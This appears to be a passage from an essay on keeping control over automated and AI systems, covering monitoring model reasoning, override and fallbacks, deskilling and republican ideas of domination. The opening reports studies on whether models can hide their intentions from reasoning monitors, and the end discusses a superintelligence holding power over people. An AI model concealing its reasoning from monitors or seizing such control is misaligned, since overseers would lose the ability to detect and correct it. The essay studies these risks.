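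Despite these results, reading a model's reasoning may still be useful. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps, and dangerous plans are likely to be hard in this way. In December 2025, OpenAI's researchers judged most leading models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. But developers can change how a model reasons the next time they train it, so people who rely on reading its reasoning have to keep checking that this still works.

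Testers can also look inside the model, as Anthropic did when it suppressed those internal patterns. This is closer to what aircraft engineers do than any behavioural test, because it doesn't depend on faults appearing in the model's behaviour. But researchers can so far interpret only a small part of a large model, much less than engineers must understand about an aircraft before it can be certified.

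Testers can instead watch the system in ordinary use, as the researchers in West Virginia did. Good behaviour in the laboratory can't then mislead them, but any failure they see will harm real people. Society can tolerate this for exhaust fumes, and perhaps for most diagnoses, because regulators and doctors can correct the fault before it has harmed very many people. Watching is much less useful if the first serious failure would also prevent anyone from correcting it.

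## Override: stopping, correcting and doing without a system

Noticing that a system has gone wrong helps only if somebody can then stop it, correct it or do its job in another way. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ask what people need in order to be in control of anything. They too define control in terms of setting and achieving goals, but add that the goals must not be a foregone conclusion. (The sun will rise tomorrow, but nobody controls it.) On their account, anyone in control needs four things:

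1. The ability to set goals, and to change them when they become unattainable or pointless.
2. A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns on the heating and then reads the temperature again.
3. Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. If the heater is too weak for a blizzard, the room will get cold even though the thermostat works perfectly.
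4. Parts whose goals fit the goals of the whole. If a driver steals a delivery company's truck, he is in control of it, but the company is no longer in control of its parcels.

An official who knows that a system has gone wrong and has decided to stop it may have no means strong enough to do so, or may depend on staff who would rather keep it running. Discussions of override tend to focus instead on whether there is a human in the loop.

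### Losing control at one level and keeping it at another

A passenger flying to Lisbon who learns mid-flight that her sister is ill in Dublin can't turn the aircraft round. But if she can buy a ticket to Dublin when she lands, she can still reach her sister, perhaps a day late. She still controls whether she gets there, which matters more to her than controlling the route.

Chin and colleagues think of goals as a hierarchy, in which people pursue lower goals for the sake of higher ones. A tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight, or go home and leave the next day. Each change gives up a lower goal to save the holiday. If he insists on his planned route, he may miss the flight and lose the holiday too. People can even gain control over a higher goal by giving up control over a lower one, which the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls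 the "control paradox". For example, a passenger is much more likely to reach his destination if he lets the pilot fly the plane than if he insists on steering it himself.

A city is in a similar position with its electricity. Its council cares whether homes have heat and the hospital stays open, and it keeps control of those things if it can change its supplier, build its own plant or bring in generators. It doesn't choose which power station supplies the town hall at noon, and would probably choose badly. In the opposite case, city officials might set the brightness of every street lamp while nobody, there or anywhere else, could change the terms on which the city got its power. Kaczynski's drift could end like that, with people making many small choices but unable to change direction.

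Control lost at a low level can also spread upwards. The *Titanic* could float with four of its watertight compartments flooded, so it would probably still have reached New York if the iceberg had opened only four. The iceberg opened more, and the ship sank. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have completed their journey, but there were too few lifeboats, and well over half the passengers died.

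### What happens when a system stops

Stopping a system is the simplest override, but it helps only if the system has a safe state, a condition people can put it in so that its failure does no further harm.

Stopping a train nearly always makes it safe. On most trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. But in 1972 a Japanese crew followed the rules and stopped a burning train inside the Hokuriku Tunnel. Thirty people died, and the railway later told its crews to drive burning trains out of tunnels before stopping.

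An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away. Regulators therefore require a twin-engined airliner to stay within a set flying time of a suitable airport, calculated on one engine. A common limit is three hours. The crew can switch off an engine or the autopilot, but someone or something must keep flying the aircraft.

A power grid can stop at once, and its automatic protection will shut down parts of it to save the generators, as happened in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. This can endanger people in lifts or on oxygen machines at home. Restarting the grid takes longer. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that don't, such as some hydroelectric plants, or import power from a neighbouring country. They reconnect a few towns at a time, keeping supply and demand in balance, and then join the restored areas together. If they connect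 too many customers at once, the grid can collapse again. The Spanish operator finished restoring its transmission network at about four in the morning, more than 15 hours after the blackout began.

If a ventilator is turned off, a patient who can't breathe without it could suffer brain damage within minutes. She needs a substitute at once, so hospitals keep a bag nearby that a nurse can squeeze by hand. During the polio epidemic of 1952, a Copenhagen hospital with far too few machines recruited about 1,500 students to squeeze such bags in shifts for weeks.

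These cases differ mainly in how much time people have. Let $T$ be the time between a failure and harm that nobody can undo. An override works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

The terms on the left are the times needed for sensing, deciding and intervening. Brakes that come on by themselves make $T$ very long, because a halted train can usually stay where it is for hours. A bag beside the bed leaves $T$ short but cuts the time needed to act to a few seconds.

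### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots were allowed to override it and had a pair of switches for doing so.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed how the plane handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose from moment to moment with the elevator, a smaller hinged surface behind the stabiliser.

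MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610, that sensor gave a false reading. According to the FAA (2020), America's aviation regulator, it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair without anyone noticing. An alert should have warned the pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display.

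The pilots had no way of knowing that MCAS was responsible, because Boeing had left it out of the crew manuals. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* reports that Boeing also tried to persuade regulators not to require more expensive simulator training. A congressional investigation accused the company of "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from pilots, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). MCAS was simple enough for any pilot to understand in a few minutes, so if the accusation is right, only Boeing's concealment kept them from understanding it.

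When a pilot pressed a switch to bring the nose up and then released it, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. This happened about 24 times on the Lion Air flight, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. Each push tilted the stabiliser by a fixed amount, however far it had already tilted, so the pushes added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator.

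To override the system, pilots had to throw two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and then turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel. The evening before the crash, another Lion Air crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

But the crew first had to recognise the problem. The bad sensor also set off a false stall warning, which shook the control column, and false warnings about speed and height. The procedure was for a stabiliser that moved continuously, but MCAS moved it intermittently. Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. CBS News reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal reports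 over several years. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines, and no rule required it to.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised version of the procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did throw the switches, as the procedure required, but by then their aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel very hard to turn. They apparently restored the power so that the motor could help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

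Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet. The FAA did so on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when satellite data suggested that the two flights had failed in the same way. This was an override at a higher level, by people who had days instead of seconds to act. The grounding was bearable because the MAX made up less than 2 percent of the world's airliners and travellers could use the rest. If every airliner had run the same software, regulators would have had to choose between accepting the danger and stopping almost all air travel.

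The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX sooner. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet, if left uncorrected, might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and an FAA too close to the company it oversaw. The FAA clearly had the power to ground aircraft, but to use it in time it needed good information and some independence from Boeing.

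The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. MCAS now compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once per event, and stops while the pilots can still control it with the elevator. Pilots also had to train for MCAS failures in a simulator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). The FAA decided that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. Training can reduce the left-hand side of the inequality a little, but the engineers made the aircraft safer mainly by lengthening $T$.

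### The ironies of automation

MCAS kept acting against the pilots' wishes, but automation can also stop when people need it. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves, though it was still flying normally. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the crew never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing 228 people.

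In her short 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, mostly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do badly when they have to take over from a failed machine. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, she wrote, but they leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. People also have to watch the machine and step in when it fails.

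Even a well-motivated person can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Someone who only monitors a plant also loses the skill of running it, so after some years an expert may be a beginner again. Yet he has to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation. He also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for this, but there isn't time for that in an emergency. An automatic controller can make things worse by compensating for a fault, so that nobody notices it until the controller reaches its limit.

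Bainbridge also pointed out that when a machine makes decisions because it is better or faster at them than people, a person can't check each one in time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The drift Kaczynski described poses the same problem on a much larger scale.

She also warned that the first people to supervise automatic plants relied on skills they had learned from manual operation, which later generations would not have. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

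Automation can make accidents less common even if it makes operators worse at handling faults. Suppose a plant run by hand develops a dangerous fault ten times a year, and its operators deal with 99 percent of these faults. They will have a disaster about once every ten years. Now suppose automation cuts the faults to one a year, but the operators get rusty and deal with only 95 percent of them. Disasters become half as common, at about one every 20 years. The operators would have to fail more than 10 percent of the time for the plant to be less safe than before.

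Yet these operators are less able to run the plant without the automation. The same change can therefore make people safer while making it harder for them to take back control, and a falling accident rate does not measure that difficulty.

### Do people really lose their skills?

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded their flying and asked them what they had been thinking about. Most could still read the instruments and steer well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying seemed to do worse at these tasks.

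The study was small, with sixteen pilots, and it can't show how much skill any of them had lost because the researchers hadn't tested them years earlier. Its results still match the two MAX crashes, in which the pilots could move the controls but struggled to work out what was wrong.

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors were very experienced.

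The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the change (226 of 795) and in 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors had become worse at looking, they were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

The study was observational, however, and something else may have caused the fall. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been hurrying, because the centres carried out 1,382 examinations in that period, with and without the software, compared with 795 before. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. A loss of skill could explain that too, but so could busier doctors or different patients.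 The study also does not show whether the doctors' detection rate would have recovered after a few weeks without the software.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different periods by running a randomised experiment with Turkish secondary-school students. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then took an exam without it scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and did about as well as those with no AI. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns students who failed to learn a skill, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost one they had used thousands of times. The experiment also suggests that the harm depends on how people use the tool and what its makers let it do.

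### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to ask where such losses could lead. It has two changing quantities, each between 0 and 1. Human capability, $H$, is how well people can do a kind of work themselves. Delegation, $D$, is the share of the work they leave to AI. The AI's own capability, $K$, stays fixed. People's capability changes according to

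$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D$$

The first term is learning. People learn only from the share of the work they still do, $1 - D$, and they learn slowly both when they know very little and when they have little left to learn. The small number $\varepsilon$, which is 0.01, lets people who have lost everything begin again. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The rates of learning and forgetting are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If everyone delegates to the same degree, delegation changes according to

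$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K - H)(1 - D) D + \delta D^2 (1 - D)$$

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly they respond. The last term, with strength $\delta$, represents social pressure, the tendency of people to do what others do.

The equations can produce a vicious circle in which people delegate, their skills fade, the AI looks better by comparison, and they delegate more. If $K$ is below 1, there are two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, people either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all their skill.

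Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some randomness in their behaviour. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when $K$ was 0.85 and to 0.16 when $K$ was 0.90. They therefore put the critical threshold for $K$ at about 0.85, though it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 under other assumptions. The paper's title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

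To place real systems on this scale, they divided AI scores on three professional or academic exams and a coding test by the scores of human experts. GPT-4's ratio was 0.86 in March 2023, and later models had higher ratios. They note that test scores may overstate how well AI does real work. Taken at face value, though, these figures put AI past the threshold more than three years ago.

The model also includes two remedies, both of which make people practise without the AI. If $K$ is 0.90, capability settles at 0.13 when the AI never fails and at 0.35 when it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Making people work without AI one day in five raises capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, which is correct but makes the result look better than it is, since people would still have lost more than two thirds of it. Keeping capability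 above one half takes two days in five without AI.

The evidence for the model is weaker than its precision suggests. For the Polish doctors, Park and colleagues calculated the rate of forgetting from the fall of 21 percent in 12 weeks:

$$\beta = \frac{-\ln(1 - 0.21)}{12} \approx 0.02 \text{ per week}$$

One measurement can always determine one unknown, so the good fit does not test the model, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also treats a finding that 38 percent of pilots had failed certain tasks as a 38 percent loss of skill. But a small loss of skill can make many pilots fail, just as a small loss of strength will make many high jumpers fail if the bar is just below the most they can clear.

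Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet use as a stand-in for delegation. The model fitted well with only three adjustable numbers. But much else changed in schools over those years, and looking something up online is not the same as delegating the mathematics. They say that they can't establish a cause, and that the threshold is a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

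### How much of the irreversibility comes from the assumptions?

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. They estimate the time as roughly $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$. But this assumes that people would go on learning as slowly as they did at the start, whereas in the equation every bit of regained skill speeds up the learning. If people start with no skill and delegate nothing, the time they need to get back to half of full capability is

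$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\left(\frac{0.5 + \varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon}\right) \approx \frac{4.6}{\alpha}$$

which is less than a twentieth of their estimate. Their own test points the same way. When they cut $\varepsilon$ from 0.25 to 0.01, recovery took 78 units of time instead of 28. If recovery time really depended on $1/\varepsilon$, it would have become 25 times as long.

At the slow learning rate fitted to school scores, 0.013, recovery to one half would take about 350 years, assuming the rate is per year. But the forgetting rate from the same fit is 0.004, so people would lose only about 4 percent of their skill in ten years of complete delegation, and they would have little to recover.

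The slow start comes mostly from the factor $H + \varepsilon$, which means that people who know almost nothing learn almost nothing, however good their teachers are. If we replace it with 1, so that beginners learn fastest, people regain half of full capability in $0.7/\alpha$, more than six times as fast. This version seems closer to the truth for an individual. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments with lists of syllables in the 1880s that people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it.

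Park and colleagues' version fits better when a whole society has lost its teachers. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had left. Engineers needed years and tens of millions of dollars to make it again, but that was still much less than a century, and they already knew it could be made.

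A different assumption about learning would let people move away from full delegation faster, but it wouldn't make them start. While everyone delegates everything, nobody practises, and the AI remains better than anyone who might try. In the model, people would keep delegating even if the AI became useless, because social pressure alone keeps $D$ at 1. That is hard to believe, but a milder version is familiar from offices where everyone uses a bad program because everyone else does.

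People who delegate one skill have time to learn another, and few regret that they can't shoe a horse. Park and colleagues tested this objection to the model with two skills, and found that the freed time helped only while the AI was good at just one of them. But in their equations, people practise only what they haven't delegated, and delegate whatever AI does better. Chess players, by contrast, still study the game for years because they enjoy it, even though computers have beaten the best of them since 1997. Enjoyment probably won't preserve the skill of restarting a power grid, so somebody will have to pay people to practise it.

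### The right to switch off and the ability to do it

A government can keep every legal right over a system but lose the practical ability to use those rights. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 officials decide 2,000 benefit claims a day until a minister replaces them with software. The law allows her to switch the software off at any time, and the software does not resist. If she has dismissed all the officials, nobody can decide the 2,000 claims due on the day she switches it off.

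If the minister has kept 40 people who can decide claims, they can handle 200 a day, and 1,800 a day will go undecided. Training replacements might take 125 working days, by which time the backlog would be 225,000. This would be painful, but the 40 could deal with the most urgent claims first and teach the newcomers. Without them, the minister would have to start by finding somebody who remembered how to do the work. By the working definition, she has ceded power over benefit claims once switching the software off would do more harm than she can accept, even though she still has the legal right to do it.

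Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating to AI does not by itself disempower people, since they may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. To be effective, those rights have to work in practice. Chin and colleagues likewise distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. One of their examples is the Swiss air force, which had fighter jets in 2014 but flew them only during office hours. When an incident happened outside those hours, it had to rely on the French and the Italians.

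The most direct way to preserve the ability to do without a system is to keep some staff who still do the work. The minister's 40 officials could decide one claim in ten, chosen at random, before seeing the software's answer. They would stay in practice, and their disagreements with the software would help to reveal its mistakes. If the software was usually right, they could use its answers to correct their own decisions before sending them out, so that the exercise didn't harm claimants. This would cost 40 salaries a year, which a finance ministry would be tempted to cut after a few years without trouble.

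Drills preserve skills that people seldom need. The FAA has recommended that airlines have pilots fly by hand more often during less busy periods. In 2015, about a decade after dropping the subject, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars because an enemy might jam or damage navigation satellites. Fortunately, the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. Park and colleagues would describe such practice as a larger $\varepsilon$, and they recommend training programmes, written records and apprenticeships to keep $\varepsilon$ above about 0.1.

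A fallback, such as the hand-squeezed bag kept beside a ventilator, can be much worse than the system it replaces, as long as it keeps people alive until that system is repaired. But it must not depend on the system that has failed. In October 2021 a mistaken command during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and from the internet. Nobody disputed the company's right to repair its own network, but its engineers could no longer reach the equipment remotely, and their usual tools for finding the fault relied on the same network. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed both their entry and their repairs.

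Facebook's services were unavailable for about six hours. Switching everything back on at once could have caused another failure, but the engineers restored the services smoothly. The company credited its "storm" drills, in which it had for years deliberately shut down parts of its system, though no drill had covered the loss of the whole network.

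## Domination: power that need not be used

Facebook's users got its services back within hours because the company wanted to restore them. If it had wanted to lock some users out for good, its drills would not have helped them. The company has little reason to do that, and most users never think about it. But some philosophers believe that such power can make people less free even if nobody uses it. They call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, not the American party.

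The usual republican example is a slave or servant with a kind master. Suppose the master has a legal right to beat his servant, sell him or forbid him to marry, but is fond of him and lets him do much as he likes. If freedom means that nobody interferes with a person's choices, the servant is largely free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, it would oddly follow that he is freer than a servant with a cruel master, and that he becomes freer still as he learns to read his master's moods. Republicans reply that a kind master and skill at reading his moods make the servant better off but not free, because he still does everything by his master's permission.

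They say the same about countries. In 1769 Joseph Priestley described the lightly governed American colonies as living in servitude, because the power that let the English take one penny from them would also let the English take their last. On this view, the servant becomes freer only if the master has less power over him or he needs the master less, so finding a better master doesn't make him freer.

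### What makes power dominating

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known definition in 1997. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that are open to the other.

Interference includes more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts as interference removing an option, replacing it or misrepresenting it. For example, an employer who would sack a woman for criticising the government replaces her option "speak out" with "speak out and lose your job".

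"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, not random. The employer can sack or keep her as he likes, and she can't stop him. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it at midnight and he refuses, he interferes with her, but on terms she set, so he doesn't dominate her.

On the third condition, Pettit worries mainly about power over basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or choosing whom to associate with. A stranger who could take the last seat in a café doesn't threaten any of these.

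Pettit tests whether power is arbitrary by asking whether the people affected can effectively contest a decision that doesn't reflect their interests or ideas. "Effectively" matters because a right to complain is worth little if nobody has to act on the complaint.

People can live under someone's power without knowing it. But Pettit thinks whoever holds the power must know they have it, since otherwise they couldn't use it.

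According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Frank Lovett, another republican, originally thought domination required different conditions: dependence, an imbalance of power and arbitrariness. He used "dependence" to mean roughly how much a person would lose by leaving the relationship. A worker who could easily find an equally good job depends very little on her boss, probably too little for him to dominate her.

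Dependence alone doesn't amount to domination. Imagine an islander who can reach the mainland only by one company's ferry. The law requires the company to carry anyone who pays the published fare, and a captain who turns her away will lose his licence. If parliament repeals that law, she will need the ferry as much as before, and it may sail at the same times for the same fare. But the owner will have gained power over her, because she will now also need his goodwill. She might hesitate before standing against his brother for the council.

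Lovett later dropped the requirement that power be unequal. Andreas Schmidt had argued in 2018 that two equally skilled gunslingers in a lawless place dominate each other, because whoever draws first can kill the other. Some philosophers resist this, and MacRae notes in *Does domination require unequal power?* that many see domination as fundamentally an unjust inequality of power. The dispute affects how we describe mutual dependence. When China and the United States can each cripple the other's industries, Lovett's earlier account implies that neither dominates the other if their power is equal, while his later one allows that both may. On either account, the threat of retaliation gives each country a reason to hold back that the ferry owner lacks.

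### A grid, a lock, a doctor and a benefits office

A well-regulated electric company is like the ferry company before the repeal. It could easily cut off a single house, but the law allows this only under set conditions, perhaps several unpaid bills and a warning, and a regulator can punish the company for breaking the rule. The household depends on the company and the two are far from equal, but the company's power isn't arbitrary.

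Republicans disagree about whether rules alone can end domination. Lovett thought power stopped being arbitrary once effective public rules reliably constrained it, whoever had written them. He accepted that even apartheid might in principle have ceased to be domination if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still have been oppressive. Pettit thinks the people subject to a power must share in controlling it. Suppose the electric company wrote its own rules, under which it cut off the poorest district first in every shortage. A family there could predict exactly when its lights would go out. Pettit's view seems better here, because the family can no more change that decision than the servant can change his master's.

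A monopoly supplier with a remote lock meets every condition. Suppose a farmer can buy combine harvesters from only one maker, which can disable any of them over the internet and answers to nobody. She has two weeks to bring in her wheat. Even if the maker never uses the lock, she will think twice before joining a lawsuit against it or letting a local mechanic open the machine. (The locks that hackers say they found in Newag's trains could have had a similar effect, though Newag disputes their account.) On Pettit's account, the maker would not yet dominate her if the lock were an old test function that everyone at the company had forgotten, but it would as soon as someone there rediscovered the function. A promise never to use the lock would not free her, because the maker could break it, but an enforced law against such locks would.

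The doctor is a harder case, because a surgeon could do far worse to her patient than an electric company could, and a patient under anaesthetic can't leave. Some feminist philosophers have objected that republicans make all caring relationships look suspect, since anyone who nurses an invalid could also badly hurt him. The best reply is that power counts as domination only if its holder could use it without serious risk of punishment. A surgeon who harmed a patient on purpose would have to face her colleagues, the licensing board and probably a court.

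Doctors often have more freedom to withhold help than to do harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom O'Shea points out that sick people can be at the mercy of someone who simply fails to provide a benefit. If only one doctor in a remote valley can prescribe a painkiller, and he needn't give a reason for refusing, his patients have reason to flatter him. He could also tell them falsely that an operation is their only choice. A second opinion would protect them from this, but only if they could get one.

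In the case of the minister who replaced 400 benefits officials with software, the claimants depend heavily on the system because they are poor and can't get the money elsewhere. If the software applies a published formula and a tribunal can reverse its decisions, a woman who loses her benefit can see which rule she failed to meet and can challenge the facts. She can reasonably regard the decision as what Pettit calls "tough luck", meaning that the system would have reached it without anyone's ill will. But the software might instead have learned its own way of scoring claims, with scores that nobody can explain, and the tribunal might merely run the program again. She would then have no effective way to contest the decision, however often she appealed.

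### Can software dominate anyone?

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that government by algorithm could reduce domination. An official can refuse a claim because he is hungry or dislikes the claimant's accent. An algorithm has no will of its own, they argue, so it can't dominate anyone, and it also gives officials less room to act on whim. But they add that citizens must be able to challenge its decisions, and that the algorithm mustn't simply pass on the will of its creators.

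If the minister can change the formula whenever she likes without answering to anyone, she dominates the claimants through the software, much as a landlord can dominate his tenants through a bailiff. She has this power even though the software has no aims. The software may even strengthen her power, because it will apply a cruel rule that 400 officials might have refused to carry out.

Some machines could have aims in the relevant sense. Pettit treats a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He uses this definition to show that a town council can be an agent. A council has no feelings apart from its members', so a republican who accepts the definition can't exclude a machine merely because it feels nothing. The machine would also have to know what it could do to people. A fixed benefits formula falls far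 short of these conditions, but a system that made plans to cut fraud and tracked how claimants responded to its threats would come much closer to meeting them.

In an intermediate case, nobody can predict what the benefits software will do, the minister can't change it without stopping all payments, and the software has no aims. The claimants are as helpless as before, but it is hard to identify anyone who dominates them.

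### Domination without a dominator

Some philosophers conclude that institutions themselves can dominate people. In *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, Hasan (2021) argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave, that labour law dominates the worker, and that we misdescribe such cases if we look only at relations between two people.

The argument goes back to nineteenth-century American labour activists, who pointed out that a few people owned all the land and tools, so a worker could not produce anything without submitting to a master. Suppose a woman is looking for her first job, and every employer in the country may sack workers at will. No particular employer has power over her yet, but she must work for one of them or go hungry, so her freedom is already limited.

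Having ten employers to choose from would not improve her position much, since each could treat her in the same way. Bryan (2023) argues in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that reasonable alternatives are not enough to avoid structural domination. The same seems true of suppliers. If the farmer could buy from ten makers of harvesters, and all ten fitted remote locks, whichever maker she chose would have power over her. Competition would help her only if some maker won customers by leaving the lock out.

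Pettit and Lovett reply that structures make domination possible, but only agents can dominate. A law that lets employers sack people at will is a source of the employers' power, just as a gun is a source of a robber's. Their view has the advantage of separating domination from bad luck, because otherwise we might have to say that a drought dominates farmers.

This reply might seem to leave people in the awkward case with nobody to complain to, but Pettit answers that a complaint need not have an offender. When a new technology makes someone's hard-won skills worthless, perhaps nobody has wronged her, but she can still complain to the state because it can put things right. The claimants can likewise complain to the government that let itself become unable to change its own software.

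That answer works as long as somebody can still put things right. If nobody could, the term "structural domination" would describe how the claimants feel but would not give them anyone to bargain with or vote out. It may be clearer to say that they have lost power without being dominated, as in the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Domination is then one way of losing power, and other ways may be no easier to reverse.

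### Advertising and social media

Hamilton argues that AI already dominates people through the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because advertisements for rings may otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the algorithm might do, as the servant does because of what his master might do.

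This isn't a very convincing case of domination. The man is avoiding a nuisance, as he would by taking an umbrella. Hamilton himself follows Pettit in saying that interference must be a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and the algorithm has no information that there is a surprise to spoil.

His other examples are stronger because people make decisions in them. Before an important Turkish election, Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some posts. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that would stand for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access to end the campaign. OpenAI may well have been right, but the voters had no say in its decision. In both cases a company made a decision about another community's politics, and the people affected could do very little about it.

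Hamilton also thinks that social media companies dominate their users because they can shape what users believe. He cites an experiment in which researchers changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts that Facebook users saw, and the users' own posts became slightly more cheerful or gloomy to match. He acknowledges newer research that eases some fears about these algorithms but says that the companies' potential influence compromises freedom anyway. He needs to show that they have this influence, because an unused power can dominate people only if it exists. If the research shows that a company couldn't change its users' politics even if it tried, the company doesn't dominate them in that respect. If it shows only that no company has tried, his argument still holds.

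Hamilton argues that users who delete their accounts would still have to disconnect almost entirely from the internet, even for work, to avoid data collection altogether. Someone who did so would still live under politicians whom other users had elected. No individual can end that dependence by leaving, because it results from other people's use of the technology.

He proposes giving users more control over what algorithms recommend to them and creating international bodies that can hold companies to account. He also treats the forced sale of TikTok's American business as a kind of check, because it made the algorithm's owners answerable to American lawmakers. But the sale doesn't give individual users any way to contest what the algorithm shows them.

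### Would a friendly superintelligence be a master?

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and with luck might be kept as pets. Much AI safety research aims to ensure that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in virtually all domains, would at least be friendly. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that friendliness would not be enough. A pet with a kind owner may be free to roam the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

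He applies Pettit's conditions to a superintelligence. It could interfere in people's choices and they could not stop it, so it would dominate them however well it treated them. Like most of the writers he is answering, he assumes it would have this power.

One objection is that a friendly AI's power wouldn't be arbitrary, because the AI would interfere only in people's interests. Pettit had said that power isn't arbitrary if something forces it to track the interests of those affected. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because nothing forces him to be benevolent and his subjects can't resist if he changes his mind.

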